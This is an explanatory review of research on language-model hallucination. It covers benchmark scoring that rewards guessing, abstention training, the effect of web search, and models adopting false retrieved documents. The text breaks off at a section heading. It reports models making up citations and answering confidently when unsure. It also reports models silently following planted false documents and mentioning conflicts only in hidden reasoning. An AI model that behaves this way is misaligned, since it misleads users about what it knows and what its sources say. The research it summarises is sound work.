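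Pretraining tends to make δ small, because if δ isn't zero, the model could predict the text better by scaling the probabilities above the threshold up or down. Later training can increase δ, and GPT-4 became less well calibrated after its final training. But poor calibration only makes it possible to avoid errors and doesn't guarantee it, since an overconfident model is also poorly calibrated and may be wrong very often.

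Accuracy also trades off against range. Kalai and colleagues cite theoretical work by Kalavasis and colleagues and by Kleinberg and Mullainathan showing that, for broad classes of languages, models that go beyond their training data either produce some invalid outputs or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. The database program is an extreme case of the second outcome. How much range a practical assistant should give up for fewer errors depends on how much harm the errors would do.

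### Why guessing pays

Developers could use the later stages of training to teach a model to abstain. Kalai and colleagues argue that this hasn't solved the problem because of how models are tested. Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Developers use these scores to choose training data, methods and models, so they end up favouring models that guess.

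Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from influential leaderboards in mid-2025. Nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to score replies to real users out of ten. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user, which could include "I don't know", should score 3 or 4, but a fair reply with factual errors should score 5 or 6.

Accuracy can be misleading, as tests of two OpenAI models show. The models were tested twice on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The second time, they were also told that only correct answers would earn credit, so they should guess if unsure.

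| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

In the ordinary test, o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini but gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When both were told to guess, GPT-5-mini scored higher than o4-mini, which got 20.2%. The instruction led GPT-5-mini to answer about 62% more of the questions, but only about one in eleven of these extra answers was right, so it had good reason to abstain.

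### Charging for errors

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to penalise wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold that the tester chooses. If a guess has probability p of being right, its expected score is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only if p is greater than t, so the model should answer only when its confidence exceeds the threshold. Suppose a model with a search engine finds nothing useful, and its best guess has a 30% chance of being right. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 (the preprint misprints it as 2), so the expected score for answering is 0.3 − 0.7 × 3, or −1.8.

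| Threshold | Penalty for an error | Expected score of the guess | Score for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.8 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.0 | 0 |

Penalizing errors is an old idea, and some human exams do it. The newer part of the proposal is to tell the model the penalty, so that the same model can guess freely in a quiz and hold back on a medical question. Otherwise, developers have to guess how cautious to make the model, and no single level of caution suits every test.

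To test this, Kalai and colleagues had four leading models answer each SimpleQA question twice, judge whether the two answers agreed, and abstain if they didn't. The researchers published scores with no penalty and with a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, so the difference between the two scores is the share of wrong answers.

| Model | Right, without the precaution | Wrong, without it | Right, with it | Wrong, with it |
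|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The precaution removed between a third and two thirds of the wrong answers but lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. The conflict disappeared when the researchers stated the scoring rule in the question. With a penalty of 1, the precaution improved all four scores. With no penalty, the models used their two attempts to pick the better answer instead of abstaining, and accuracy rose by one or two points.

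Stating the rule helped even without the precaution. With a penalty of 1, it raised Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.22. But with penalties of 3 and 9 and no precaution, all four models were overconfident even though they were told the penalty. They scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

This is good evidence that accuracy scores make a useful precaution look bad, but weaker evidence that they are the main reason hallucination persists, because the researchers did not train models under different scoring rules and compare them. They also acknowledge that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models, even though most benchmarks still give no credit for abstaining. Developers evidently have other reasons to reduce errors, such as keeping their customers.

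### Which causes search can reach

Kalai and colleagues accept that retrieval reduces hallucination but warn that it does not solve the whole problem. Their result about scoring applies to any model, including one with a search engine. When a search fails to produce a confident answer, ordinary grading still gives an average of 0.3 points for a guess with a 30% chance of being right and nothing for admitting that the search failed. Some questions will also remain unanswerable however good search becomes, such as the birthday of someone who has never made it public.

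The two diagnoses therefore concern different parts of the same error rate. Better search reduces how often the model has to guess or abstain, and better incentives affect which it does. Other causes of hallucination need different remedies, as these examples from Kalai and colleagues suggest.

| Cause | Example | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| The fact is rare or absent in training | An obscure person's birthday | Search, if someone has published the fact |
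| The model represents the problem badly | Counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" | Step-by-step reasoning or a program |
| The training text contains falsehoods | A popular conspiracy theory | Reliable sources, or training on human feedback |
| The question is unlike the training text | Whether a pound of feathers is heavier than a pound of lead | Training on more varied questions |
| The computation is infeasible | Decrypting a message without the key | Abstention |
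| Scoring rewards a guess | Any question the model can't answer | A scoring rule that makes errors costly |

Search directly addresses the first cause and can help with the third if it returns trustworthy pages. It can also help a model abstain, because a careful search that finds nothing is evidence that the answer may not be available. The model benefits only if it has learned to act on that evidence.

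### Knowledge and abstention in the models of late 2026

If knowledge and willingness to abstain are separate, some models should be strong in one and weak in the other. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark that shows this difference, developed by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Models answer factual questions from memory, without search or supplied documents, on subjects such as law, health, business and software engineering. The current version has 3,000 questions and leaves out some that had become too easy.

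Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports three main measures. Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. The net score is, in effect, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right, including those it declined or answered only partly. A model that answers 80% of the questions correctly and has a hallucination rate of 50% is therefore wrong on only 10% of all questions.

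Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The difference between the two is the share of questions it gets wrong, about 12%. It declines or only partly answers the remaining 9%. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it doesn't get right, is therefore about 57%.

Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a hallucination rate of only 4%, so it must get fewer than 4% of all the questions wrong. Its accuracy is also lower. It can't be above about 66%, or the model would have one of the three best net scores, which all belong to versions of Claude Fable 5.2. LFM3-1.7B has the next-lowest hallucination rate, 8%. With only 1.7 billion parameters, it can't store nearly as many facts as the leading systems, but it has evidently learned to decline to answer some questions.

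Which behaviour is better depends on the cost of an error. The net score charges one point, and on that measure Claude Fable 5.2 wins easily. With a penalty of 9, it would score 79 − 9 × 12, or −29, which is worse than the zero it would get for silence. (It might answer fewer questions if someone told it about the penalty.)

Artificial Analysis (2026) tested two earlier versions on the older set of questions, and the results show how a gain in accuracy can hide a loss.

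| Model | Right | Wrong, of those not right | Wrong, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.4% | 63.6% | 22.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.2% | 72.6% | 23.8% |

The newer version answered 1.8 percentage points more of the questions correctly and 1.8 points more incorrectly, so the net score did not change. A leaderboard based on accuracy would have shown only the improvement.

Some leaderboards have started to correct for this. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes an overall index that gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10% and the avoidance of hallucination a weight of 5%. A model that answers half of the questions correctly and abstains on the rest earns 5 points for accuracy and 5 for avoiding hallucination. If it guesses on the rest instead and gets 30% of those right, it earns 6.5 points for accuracy and none for avoiding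 hallucination, because it now gives a wrong answer to every question it doesn't get right. Abstaining therefore scores higher in this case. But another 10% of the index comes from HLE-Diamond, a set of very hard questions on which only a right answer earns credit, so guessing can still raise a model's score there. The index is a partial version of the reform that Kalai and colleagues want.

### Training models to abstain

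Developers can also put the penalty into training. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a hallucination. This is the scoring rule from Kalai and colleagues with a threshold of 0.5. Training this way reduced hallucinations by 28.9% across four benchmarks, compared with training that rewarded only right answers. It helped both with and without retrieved documents, which supports the view that search and incentives address different parts of the problem.

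A second approach rewards a model for stating its confidence accurately. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had a model give an answer and a confidence, q, between 0 and 1. The reward is:

c − (q − c)²

c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right. If the model states a confidence of 0.9, its expected reward is −0.27. If it states 0.3, its expected reward is 0.09, the highest it can get with that answer. Ordinary training on correctness would pay 0.3 in both cases, so it gives the model no reason to report its doubts. Damani and colleagues found that their reward improved calibration without reducing accuracy, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse.

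Both methods need questions with known answers. Many requests, such as one for a short biography, have no single answer to compare with. Retrieval can help with incentives in these cases. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) used retrieved documents to grade a model's output during training. The output earned a reward of 1 if the check found no errors and 0 otherwise. This reduced the hallucination rate in long answers by 39.3%. On PopQA, the set of questions about subjects of varying popularity, the trained model gave 44.4% fewer wrong answers, partly because it had learned to say "I don't know" when it lacked the knowledge.

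This reward is either 1 or 0, like the scoring that Kalai and colleagues criticise, but it treats abstention differently. "I don't know" contains no claim that a document could contradict. If it passes the check, it always scores at least as well as a guess, and a model trained only to maximise this reward would never answer. This training therefore needs something to keep the model informative, such as the penalty for drifting from its earlier behaviour that RLHF also uses.

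Unlike in RAG, the retrieved documents here shape what the model learns during training, so it may guess less even when it later answers without searching. But the method shares some of RAG's weaknesses. If the search finds no relevant documents, training may fail to penalize a false statement, and if it finds unreliable ones, training may penalize a true statement.

### Whether experience of the world would help

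The third diagnosis goes further than the other two, because it concerns whether a model can learn what words mean. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, define meaning as the relation between words and what speakers use them to communicate. They argue that a system trained only on the form of language (words and their patterns) cannot learn that relation.

They illustrate this with two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns the patterns in their messages, although it has never seen the things they discuss. Eventually it cuts the cable and impersonates one of them. It can keep up small talk, but when the other person reports a bear attack and asks how to make a weapon from sticks, the octopus can't give useful advice because it doesn't know what bears and sticks are.

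This thought experiment does suggest that a model that has learned only from text should do well on routine exchanges and fail when an answer depends on how physical things behave in an unfamiliar situation. That prediction hasn't held up well in its simple form, since chatbots that learned mostly from text now give sensible advice about bears and sticks. Bender and Koller could reply that the internet contains far more about such emergencies than the octopus overheard, and that good advice doesn't prove understanding. Both replies are reasonable, but they make the theory less useful for predicting when a model will say something false.

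Bisk and colleagues offer a more practical version with five "world scopes", from small text collections to social life, each of which supplies something the previous ones lack. Perception and action could plausibly reduce some false statements, such as claims about which objects fit inside others or how a material behaves when wet. They are much less likely to help with birthdays or court rulings, which people also have to learn from records.

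Coelho Mollo and Millière also separate meaning from accuracy in their reply to the sceptics. On their account, a model's internal state refers to something in the world if it carries information about that thing and learning has selected it for doing so. A model can meet these conditions and still be wrong. When it gives the wrong birthday for Kalai, its answer is false only if it refers to Kalai. Connecting a model's words more firmly to the world would therefore not by itself make its statements true.

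The differences between current models point the same way. When Claude Fable 5.2 doesn't answer a question correctly, it gives a wrong answer 57% of the time, compared with 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Differences in training and in how readily each model abstains are a much more plausible explanation for this gap than a large difference in experience of the world. To test the third diagnosis properly, researchers would need to train two models on the same text, give one additional experience through perception or action, and compare their false statements on subjects the text covers.

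Social experience may be the most relevant kind, though for a reason closer to the second diagnosis. Kalai and colleagues remark that people learn the value of admitting uncertainty outside school, where someone who makes up birthdays is soon embarrassed. On this view, people learn not to guess because their mistakes have consequences. Developers can give a model similar feedback by penalizing errors in training, without giving it a camera or a body.

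## How much search lowers hallucination in current models

The cleanest way to measure the effect of search is to ask one model the same questions with and without a search tool. Comparisons between different models also reflect differences in how much each has memorised and how readily it declines to answer. In the available comparisons, the effect of search ranges from nearly eliminating errors on quiz questions to making no clear difference on some legal questions.

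### Short factual questions

With web search, models can nearly solve tests of short questions that have one settled answer. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites a score of 95.1% on SimpleQA, one such test, for GPT-5-thinking with web search. GPT-5-thinking is the version of OpenAI's GPT-5 that reasons before answering. An older system, GPT-4o Search Preview, reached 90%. About 3% of SimpleQA's questions are probably faulty, so even a perfect system might not score much above 97%.

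Without search, GPT-5 got 44% of SimpleQA questions wrong when Kalai and colleagues tested it. With search, it was right 95.1% of the time in a different test, so it was wrong at most 4.9% of the time. Search therefore seems to have removed roughly nine in ten errors, though the comparison is inexact because the tests differed and the model's settings may have too.

SimpleQA suits search unusually well because each question has a single answer that should not change over time, so one good page is enough. Search can help less on some other tests, such as LongFact, which tests long answers about subjects that the web covers thoroughly. Fan and colleagues note that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, the technical document published with the model, reports a hallucination rate of around 1% on LongFact even without browsing. Search could therefore lower the rate by about one percentage point at most.

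Google DeepMind's FACTS benchmark has one set of questions that models answer from memory and another that they answer with a search tool. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* gives the scores from the benchmark's launch.

| Model | Accuracy from memory | Accuracy with search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6% | 73.2% |

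The three models' scores are 46 points apart when they answer from memory and 11 points apart when they can search, which suggests that search makes up for much of what a model hasn't memorised. But the two columns appear to use different questions, so the gap between them does not measure the effect of search. Higher accuracy also doesn't always mean less hallucination. Claude Opus 4.5 left about a third of SimpleQA unanswered when Kalai and colleagues tested it, so some of its extra right answers with search probably replace abstentions rather than errors. Even the best model failed on 16% of the search questions.

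Developers' own figures for newer models need careful reading. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra carries a disclaimer that its scores are the maximum at any effort, meaning the best result across settings that vary how long the model reasons. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told the magazine that Astra's system card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations. A fair test of search compares results with and without it at the same effort setting, which a table of best results doesn't guarantee.

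### How HalluHard works

Fan and colleagues built HalluHard because models with search already scored close to the maximum on easier tests. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Experts in each field reviewed them. The questions on research papers come from the abstracts of papers published up to 2023. Half of these papers are obscure, with between 5 and 30 citations, and half are famous, with more than 1,000. A typical question is how survival analysis, a family of statistical methods, handles incomplete observations.

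Each conversation has three turns. After each of the model's first two answers, a second language model plays the user and asks a natural follow-up question. Every question comes with an instruction to support factual claims with in-text citations.

An automated judge, based on GPT-5-mini, then checks the answers in the three fields that rely on citations. It picks out individual claims that have a source attached. For each claim it searches the web in up to five rounds, opens the most promising pages and PDFs, and selects up to about 1,500 words of relevant text. It counts the claim as a hallucination if it finds either a reference failure or a content-grounding failure, and partial support from the source isn't enough. The hallucination rate is:

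H = hallucinated claims / claims checked

In one example, a model cited the SimpleQA paper to support the claim that the test covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper exists and the citation was correct, but the paper requires answers that do not change over time, so the claim failed. A judge that checked only the title would have passed it. If a model states that it is unsure what a source contains, that does not count as a hallucination.

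Programming answers rarely cite anything, so the judge checks the whole response. It marks the response as hallucinated if any installation command, import or function call relies on something that doesn't exist, such as an invented argument to a real function.

To test the judge, two postgraduate students labelled more than 120 claims from ten answers to research questions, which took about ten hours. The judge matched their agreed labels 97.0% of the time on whether the source was right and 87.9% of the time on whether it supported the claim. The students agreed with each other on 92.5% of the decisions about support. SAFE, an earlier automated judge that reads only the snippets a search engine displays, matched the agreed labels 81.8% of the time.

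Ten answers from one field are little evidence that the judge is reliable on law or medicine. But errors that are equally common with and without search would make search look less useful than it is. If the judge wrongly failed one sound claim in ten and wrongly passed one bad claim in ten, a true fall from 62.5% to 25% would appear as a fall from 60% to 30%. Errors that affect one condition more than the other are more worrying. For example, a judge that sees only part of a long paper may miss the passage that supports a claim, which would count against a model that searches for papers and cites them.

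### The same models with and without search

The main results cover 100 of the opening questions in each of the three citation fields and all 200 in programming. The researchers tested 15 model configurations without search, but only two with it. They left Gemini out of the search tests because their judge could not open the links it returned, and the open-weight models because their interfaces did not offer search.

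| Field | Claude Opus 4.5 | With search | GPT-5.2-thinking | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research questions | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved the average hallucination rate for Opus and cut it by 29% for GPT-5.2-thinking. Moving from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, both without extended reasoning, lowered the average from 71.8% to 58.8%, and turning reasoning on lowered it to 53.8%. Adding search lowered it by another 15.6 points, slightly more than the 13-point drop from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2.

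The average mixes rates per claim with a rate per programming response. On the three citation fields alone, the hallucination rate fell from 71.5% to 30.6% for Opus and from 60.9% to 45.7% for GPT-5.2-thinking, so the two models differ more than in the headline averages.

Without a search tool, a model on HalluHard has to cite sources from memory for detailed claims, some of them about papers that few people have read. Many of those claims may be true but carry the wrong citation, so Opus's 84% hallucination rate without search doesn't mean that 84% of what it writes about research is false. Search lowers the rate partly by helping the model find sources to cite, and this effect may be larger than its effect on whether the claims are true.

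### The two rates that went up

Search didn't help everywhere. With it, Opus's rate rose from 25.7% to 29.0% on programming, and GPT-5.2-thinking's rose from 33.5% to 35.6% on legal cases. Both rises are small enough to be chance, so they are weak evidence that search can cause hallucination. With 600 programming responses in each condition, the 3.3-point rise is about 1.3 times its standard error, the typical size of a chance difference. The legal rise is about 1.2 times its standard error. These calculations treat every response and claim as independent, but three turns come from each conversation, so the true uncertainty is larger.

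About two thirds of the rise in Opus's hallucination rate on programming came from Elixir, where the rate went from 23.3% to 32.0%. Its rate in R didn't change. GPT-5.2-thinking's rate fell in all four languages, including from 30.0% to 11.3% in Python. So search can help a model avoid inventing functions, but it didn't help Opus on this test.

Search also changed GPT-5.2's hallucination rate on legal questions much less than reasoning effort did. When Fan and colleagues tested the model without search, the rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% with low effort, 33.5% with medium and 25.7% with high. The search comparison used medium, the default. A developer who reported the best result at any effort could have listed 25.7%, which is lower than the rate with search. The safest conclusion about law is that search gave GPT-5.2-thinking no detectable benefit, while it lowered Opus's rate by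 nearly 12 percentage points.

### Invented sources and unsupported claims

The paper reports the two kinds of failure separately for the research questions. A claim can fail both checks, for instance when the source doesn't exist. The last row of this table is the total rate minus the reference failures, which leaves the claims that cite a real, correctly identified source that doesn't support them.

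| Share of claims on research questions | Opus | Opus with search | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference failure | 38.6% | 7.0% | 28.1% | 6.4% |
| Content-grounding failure | 83.9% | 29.5% | 73.8% | 51.6% |
| Either failure | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Real source, unsupported claim | 45.4% | 22.6% | 47.2% | 46.2% |

Search removed about four fifths of the reference failures, such as citations of phantom papers, for both models.

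The last row is much less encouraging for GPT-5.2-thinking. Almost half of its claims cited a real source that didn't support them, whether it searched or not. Among only the claims that cited a real source, the unsupported share fell with search from about 66% to 49%, compared with a fall from about 74% to 24% for Opus. But search also led GPT-5.2-thinking to cite real sources for many more of its claims, which gave it more chances to misreport them.

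File formats may explain part of this difference. Many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which Fan and colleagues found the models could not open directly from search results. A model might therefore see a paper's title and abstract but have to guess at the details. GPT more often retrieved research papers, while Claude cited far more encyclopedic sources, which are usually ordinary web pages. If file formats did matter, Opus's advantage comes partly from choosing sources that it could read and the judge could check easily. An expert might still prefer the original paper to an encyclopedia entry. Repeating the test with a working PDF reader would show how much of the gap is due to access.

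### Newer models

The models in the published comparison date from late 2025. In a November 2026 tally of HalluHard results, GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest models available, still hallucinated on 27.2% of the checked items even with search. The question set had changed by then, so comparing this figure with GPT-5.2-thinking's 38.2% doesn't show how much Astra improved.

The same tally gives Claude Fable 5 a rate of 38.9% with search. According to a machine-written summary from July 2026, search had raised this model's rate. That seems to be wrong, because the post it summarised gave two rates without search, 50.9% and 59.7%, both well above 38.9%. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the questions changed.

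### Legal research tools

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested AI legal research tools that LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters had sold as a solution to hallucination. The tools retrieve documents from the companies' own legal databases before answering. LexisNexis had advertised its linked legal citations as free of hallucinations.

Magesh and colleagues wrote more than 200 legal questions and registered their plan before running the test, which made it harder to change the analysis later to fit a conclusion. Some questions were about general legal research, some about a particular jurisdiction or a recent change in the law, and some about simple facts of a case. Others contained a false premise. The researchers read the answers themselves and counted one as hallucinated if it contained a false statement about the law or a false claim that a source supported a statement.

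| System | Answers with hallucination |
|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 17% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 33% |
| GPT-4, without retrieval | 43% |

The specialist tools did better than GPT-4, but they still hallucinated far too often for a lawyer to skip checking their answers. Ask Practical Law AI's hallucination rate understates how unreliable its answers were, because the tool gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions. More than two in five of its complete answers must have been wrong. Lexis+ AI had the same hallucination rate but was far more useful, because it answered 65% of all the questions accurately.

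One question was why Justice Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell*, the US Supreme Court decision that legalised same-sex marriage. Ginsburg had joined the majority, but Ask Practical Law AI accepted the false premise and added more false information about the case. Retrieval can supply the decision, but that helps only if the model checks the question's premise against it.

This study is weaker evidence about search than about the products. The companies' tools may have used different models from the GPT-4 version in the test, and outsiders couldn't turn off the tools' retrieval. The tools have also changed since the 2024 tests. HalluHard is a partial follow-up with newer general-purpose models, because it took 200 of its 250 legal questions from Magesh and colleagues. With web search, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-thinking failed on 33.0% and 35.6% of claims. Those rates are similar to Westlaw's, but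 HalluHard counted claims, whereas Magesh and colleagues counted whole answers.

HalluHard's legal judge is also very strict, and fails a claim if its citation gives the right case but the wrong year, court or page. A lawyer would want to correct such an error but would probably mind it less than an invented ruling.

### Why the results differ so much

Answering a SimpleQA question takes one fact, which is often in a single sentence on a web page. HalluHard questions require an explanation, so the model has to find several sources, combine them and tie each claim to the right one. Doing well on SimpleQA is therefore little evidence that a model will do well on HalluHard. Search can also fail before the model writes anything. *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs* describes a test in which Mirac Suzgun and colleagues at Stanford University and the company Together AI gave six popular models web-search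 tools and asked them about the news. The models were worst at finding the relevant reports.

In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions, some about obscure but real artworks and papers and some about invented ones. Models were more likely to abstain on the invented items and to guess on the obscure ones. The researchers suggest that the training text contains enough about an obscure item to make a guess seem worthwhile, but not enough to make it right. The same pattern could make a model skip a search it needs because the name looks familiar.

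Rarity has a similar effect in programming. Without search or extended reasoning, GPT-5 hallucinated in 28.7% of its Python responses and 62.0% of its responses in Elixir, a much less common language.

In all three fields that require citations, hallucination rates rose as the conversation went on. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models building on their own earlier mistakes. They found that between about 4% and 20% of the incorrect references in first answers on research questions came up again later (19 of 152 for GPT-5.2-thinking without search). Repeated errors probably don't explain the whole rise, because the follow-up questions were more specific than the opening ones and may have been harder. Nobody tested this by asking the same follow-up in a fresh conversation. In programming, hallucination rates fell as the conversation went on. Those conversations started with a broad request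 and narrowed to fixing a particular function, which gave the models less opportunity to invent things.

The same answers can have different hallucination rates depending on whether failures are counted by claim or by answer. If each answer makes five claims, one claim in three fails, and the failures are independent, the rate is 33% by claim but 87% by answer, because one failed claim is enough to count the whole answer. Real failures tend to cluster in the same answers, so the rate by answer would be somewhat lower in practice, but still far above the rate by claim.

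Measured hallucination rates also depend on how answers that are neither right nor wrong are scored. *The Scoring Problem in Multi-Model LLM Benchmarks* analyses 3,950 responses from five models to TruthfulQA questions. The hallucination rate ranged from 8.9% to 31.3% depending on how the scoring handled abstentions, refusals on policy grounds and responses that the judging model couldn't classify.

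These choices can reverse the apparent effect of search, because search changes how often a model abstains. Here is an example with a hypothetical model given 100 questions.

| | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 40 | 80 |
| Wrong | 30 | 15 |
| No answer | 30 | 5 |
| Wrong, of all questions | 30% | 15% |
| Wrong, of questions answered | 43% | 16% |
| Wrong, of questions not answered correctly | 50% | 75% |

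Search halves the number of false answers in this example. But the last measure, which AA-Omniscience calls the hallucination rate, rises from 50% to 75%, because search turns most of the abstentions into right answers and leaves a smaller, harder group of failures. The shares of all questions answered wrongly and correctly are more useful for deciding whether to turn search on.

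## Whether answers follow their sources and whether readers can tell

An answer can still be wrong after a search has found a relevant page. The page may not settle the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a page that places Ali in Paris when the question asks for a country, since there is a Paris in Texas as well as in France. Pages can also conflict with one another or with what the model learned in training. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) reports an answer that cited two sources on the film *Good Grief*, one dating it to 2023 and the other to 2024. The page itself may be false, like the Google Scholar entry for the phantom paper. Even when the page is accurate, the model may add something to it. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat,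 2026) describes an article about a woman who faced up to 15 years in prison. The model's summary also gave the date of her arrest, which the article didn't support.

### When the documents don't contain the answer

Joren and colleagues call retrieved text sufficient if it contains enough information for a definite, plausible answer. The answer doesn't have to be true, so a false document can be sufficient. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro to apply this definition, and it matched people's judgements in 93% of 115 test cases. The retrieved text was insufficient for 55.4% of the questions in Musique, a dataset where each question requires two to four facts.

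They then compared how often models abstained with and without documents.

| Model | Abstained without documents | Abstained with documents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

A model should abstain less once it has the facts, but all the models often gave a wrong answer when the text was insufficient. Joren and colleagues suggest that having any extra text may make a model more confident. Gemini's fall in abstention may overstate the effect, since a model that declines every question without documents has probably taken its instructions as a reason not to answer from memory.

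Even when the text was sufficient, the models usually gave wrong answers more often than they abstained, so perfect retrieval would not have eliminated wrong answers. But the leading models correctly answered between 35% and 62% of questions with insufficient text. Sometimes they had already learned the missing fact, and sometimes they had an even chance of guessing the answer to a yes-or-no question. A rule that made the model abstain whenever the text was insufficient would lose these correct answers.

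Joren and colleagues predicted which answers would be wrong by combining the model's own confidence with a judgement of whether the sources contained enough information to answer the question. The system then withheld the answers most likely to be wrong. This raised by 2–10% the share of given answers that were correct, though for one model on Musique, adding the sufficiency judgement gave no improvement over confidence alone. They also trained models on examples where the right response was "I don't know", but the models still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained.

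All of these models date from 2024. Some newer ones abstain much more readily when they answer from memory, as Gemini 4 Argon does on AA-Omniscience, but that benchmark doesn't test what a model does with an inadequate document.

### When a document contradicts what the model knows

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) measured how often models adopt a document's answer over their own first answer. They wrote 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, sports records and recent news, and asked the models each one with and without a document that contained the answer. They then changed the answer in the document by varying amounts. In one question, the correct maximum daily dose of olanzapine was 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg without the document. It changed its answer to 30 mg when the document gave that figure and to 45 mg when the document gave that false figure, but answered 20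 mg again when the document gave 300 mg.

| Model | Gave up a correct answer for a false document | Kept a wrong answer despite a correct document |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3 | 52.9% | 4.1% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 4.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 5.7% |

The models were much more likely to follow a false document than to reject a correct one. How much this matters depends on how often documents are false. The following figures cover only cases where either the document or the model's first answer is right, but not both. If the document is right in half of these cases, Claude Opus gets 74% of them right, while a model that always followed the document would get 50%. If the document is right in 90% of them, Opus gets 87% right and the model that always follows the document gets 90%. Opus does better than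 that model only when the document is wrong in more than about 15% of these cases.

Wu and colleagues also found that models were more likely to accept a false figure when it was closer to the truth and when they had been less confident in their first answer. Both tendencies are sensible, but they leave models vulnerable to small, believable errors.

In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of error on newer models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They chose 86 advanced exam questions in psychology, economics and health that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time. For each question, another model wrote a realistic document that argued for the most plausible wrong answer. The researchers then asked the question again with the document attached.

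In most cases, the models gave the document's answer. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 kept their own answers more often than the others. Counting responses to two older sets of questions, only about a third of the responses mentioned that the document conflicted with the model's own answer. Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek mentioned the conflict noticeably more often in their reasoning than in their answers. Chat services often hide the reasoning, so many users would never see the warning.

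Luo and colleagues also put the false documents into everyday requests, such as updating personal notes or drafting an official leaflet. Nearly every response flagged the problem when a document was obviously implausible, but only about a quarter did for the most plausible documents. Users therefore got the fewest warnings about the errors they were least likely to notice. Sonnet 5 often refused the riskier tasks, while GPT-5.4 usually did the work and corrected the false claim more often than any other model.

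Luo and colleagues selected convincing falsehoods, so these results don't show that models have become easier to mislead since *ClashEval*. They also gave the models no standing instructions about how to treat documents, though a developer could add them. Performance also varies a lot between settings. On *KC-Bench* (2026), a test of models that carry out tasks while facing such conflicts, Gemini 3 Flash succeeded in 80% of personal assistant tasks but only 7% of tasks in another domain.

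### Unsupported claims in Google's AI Overviews

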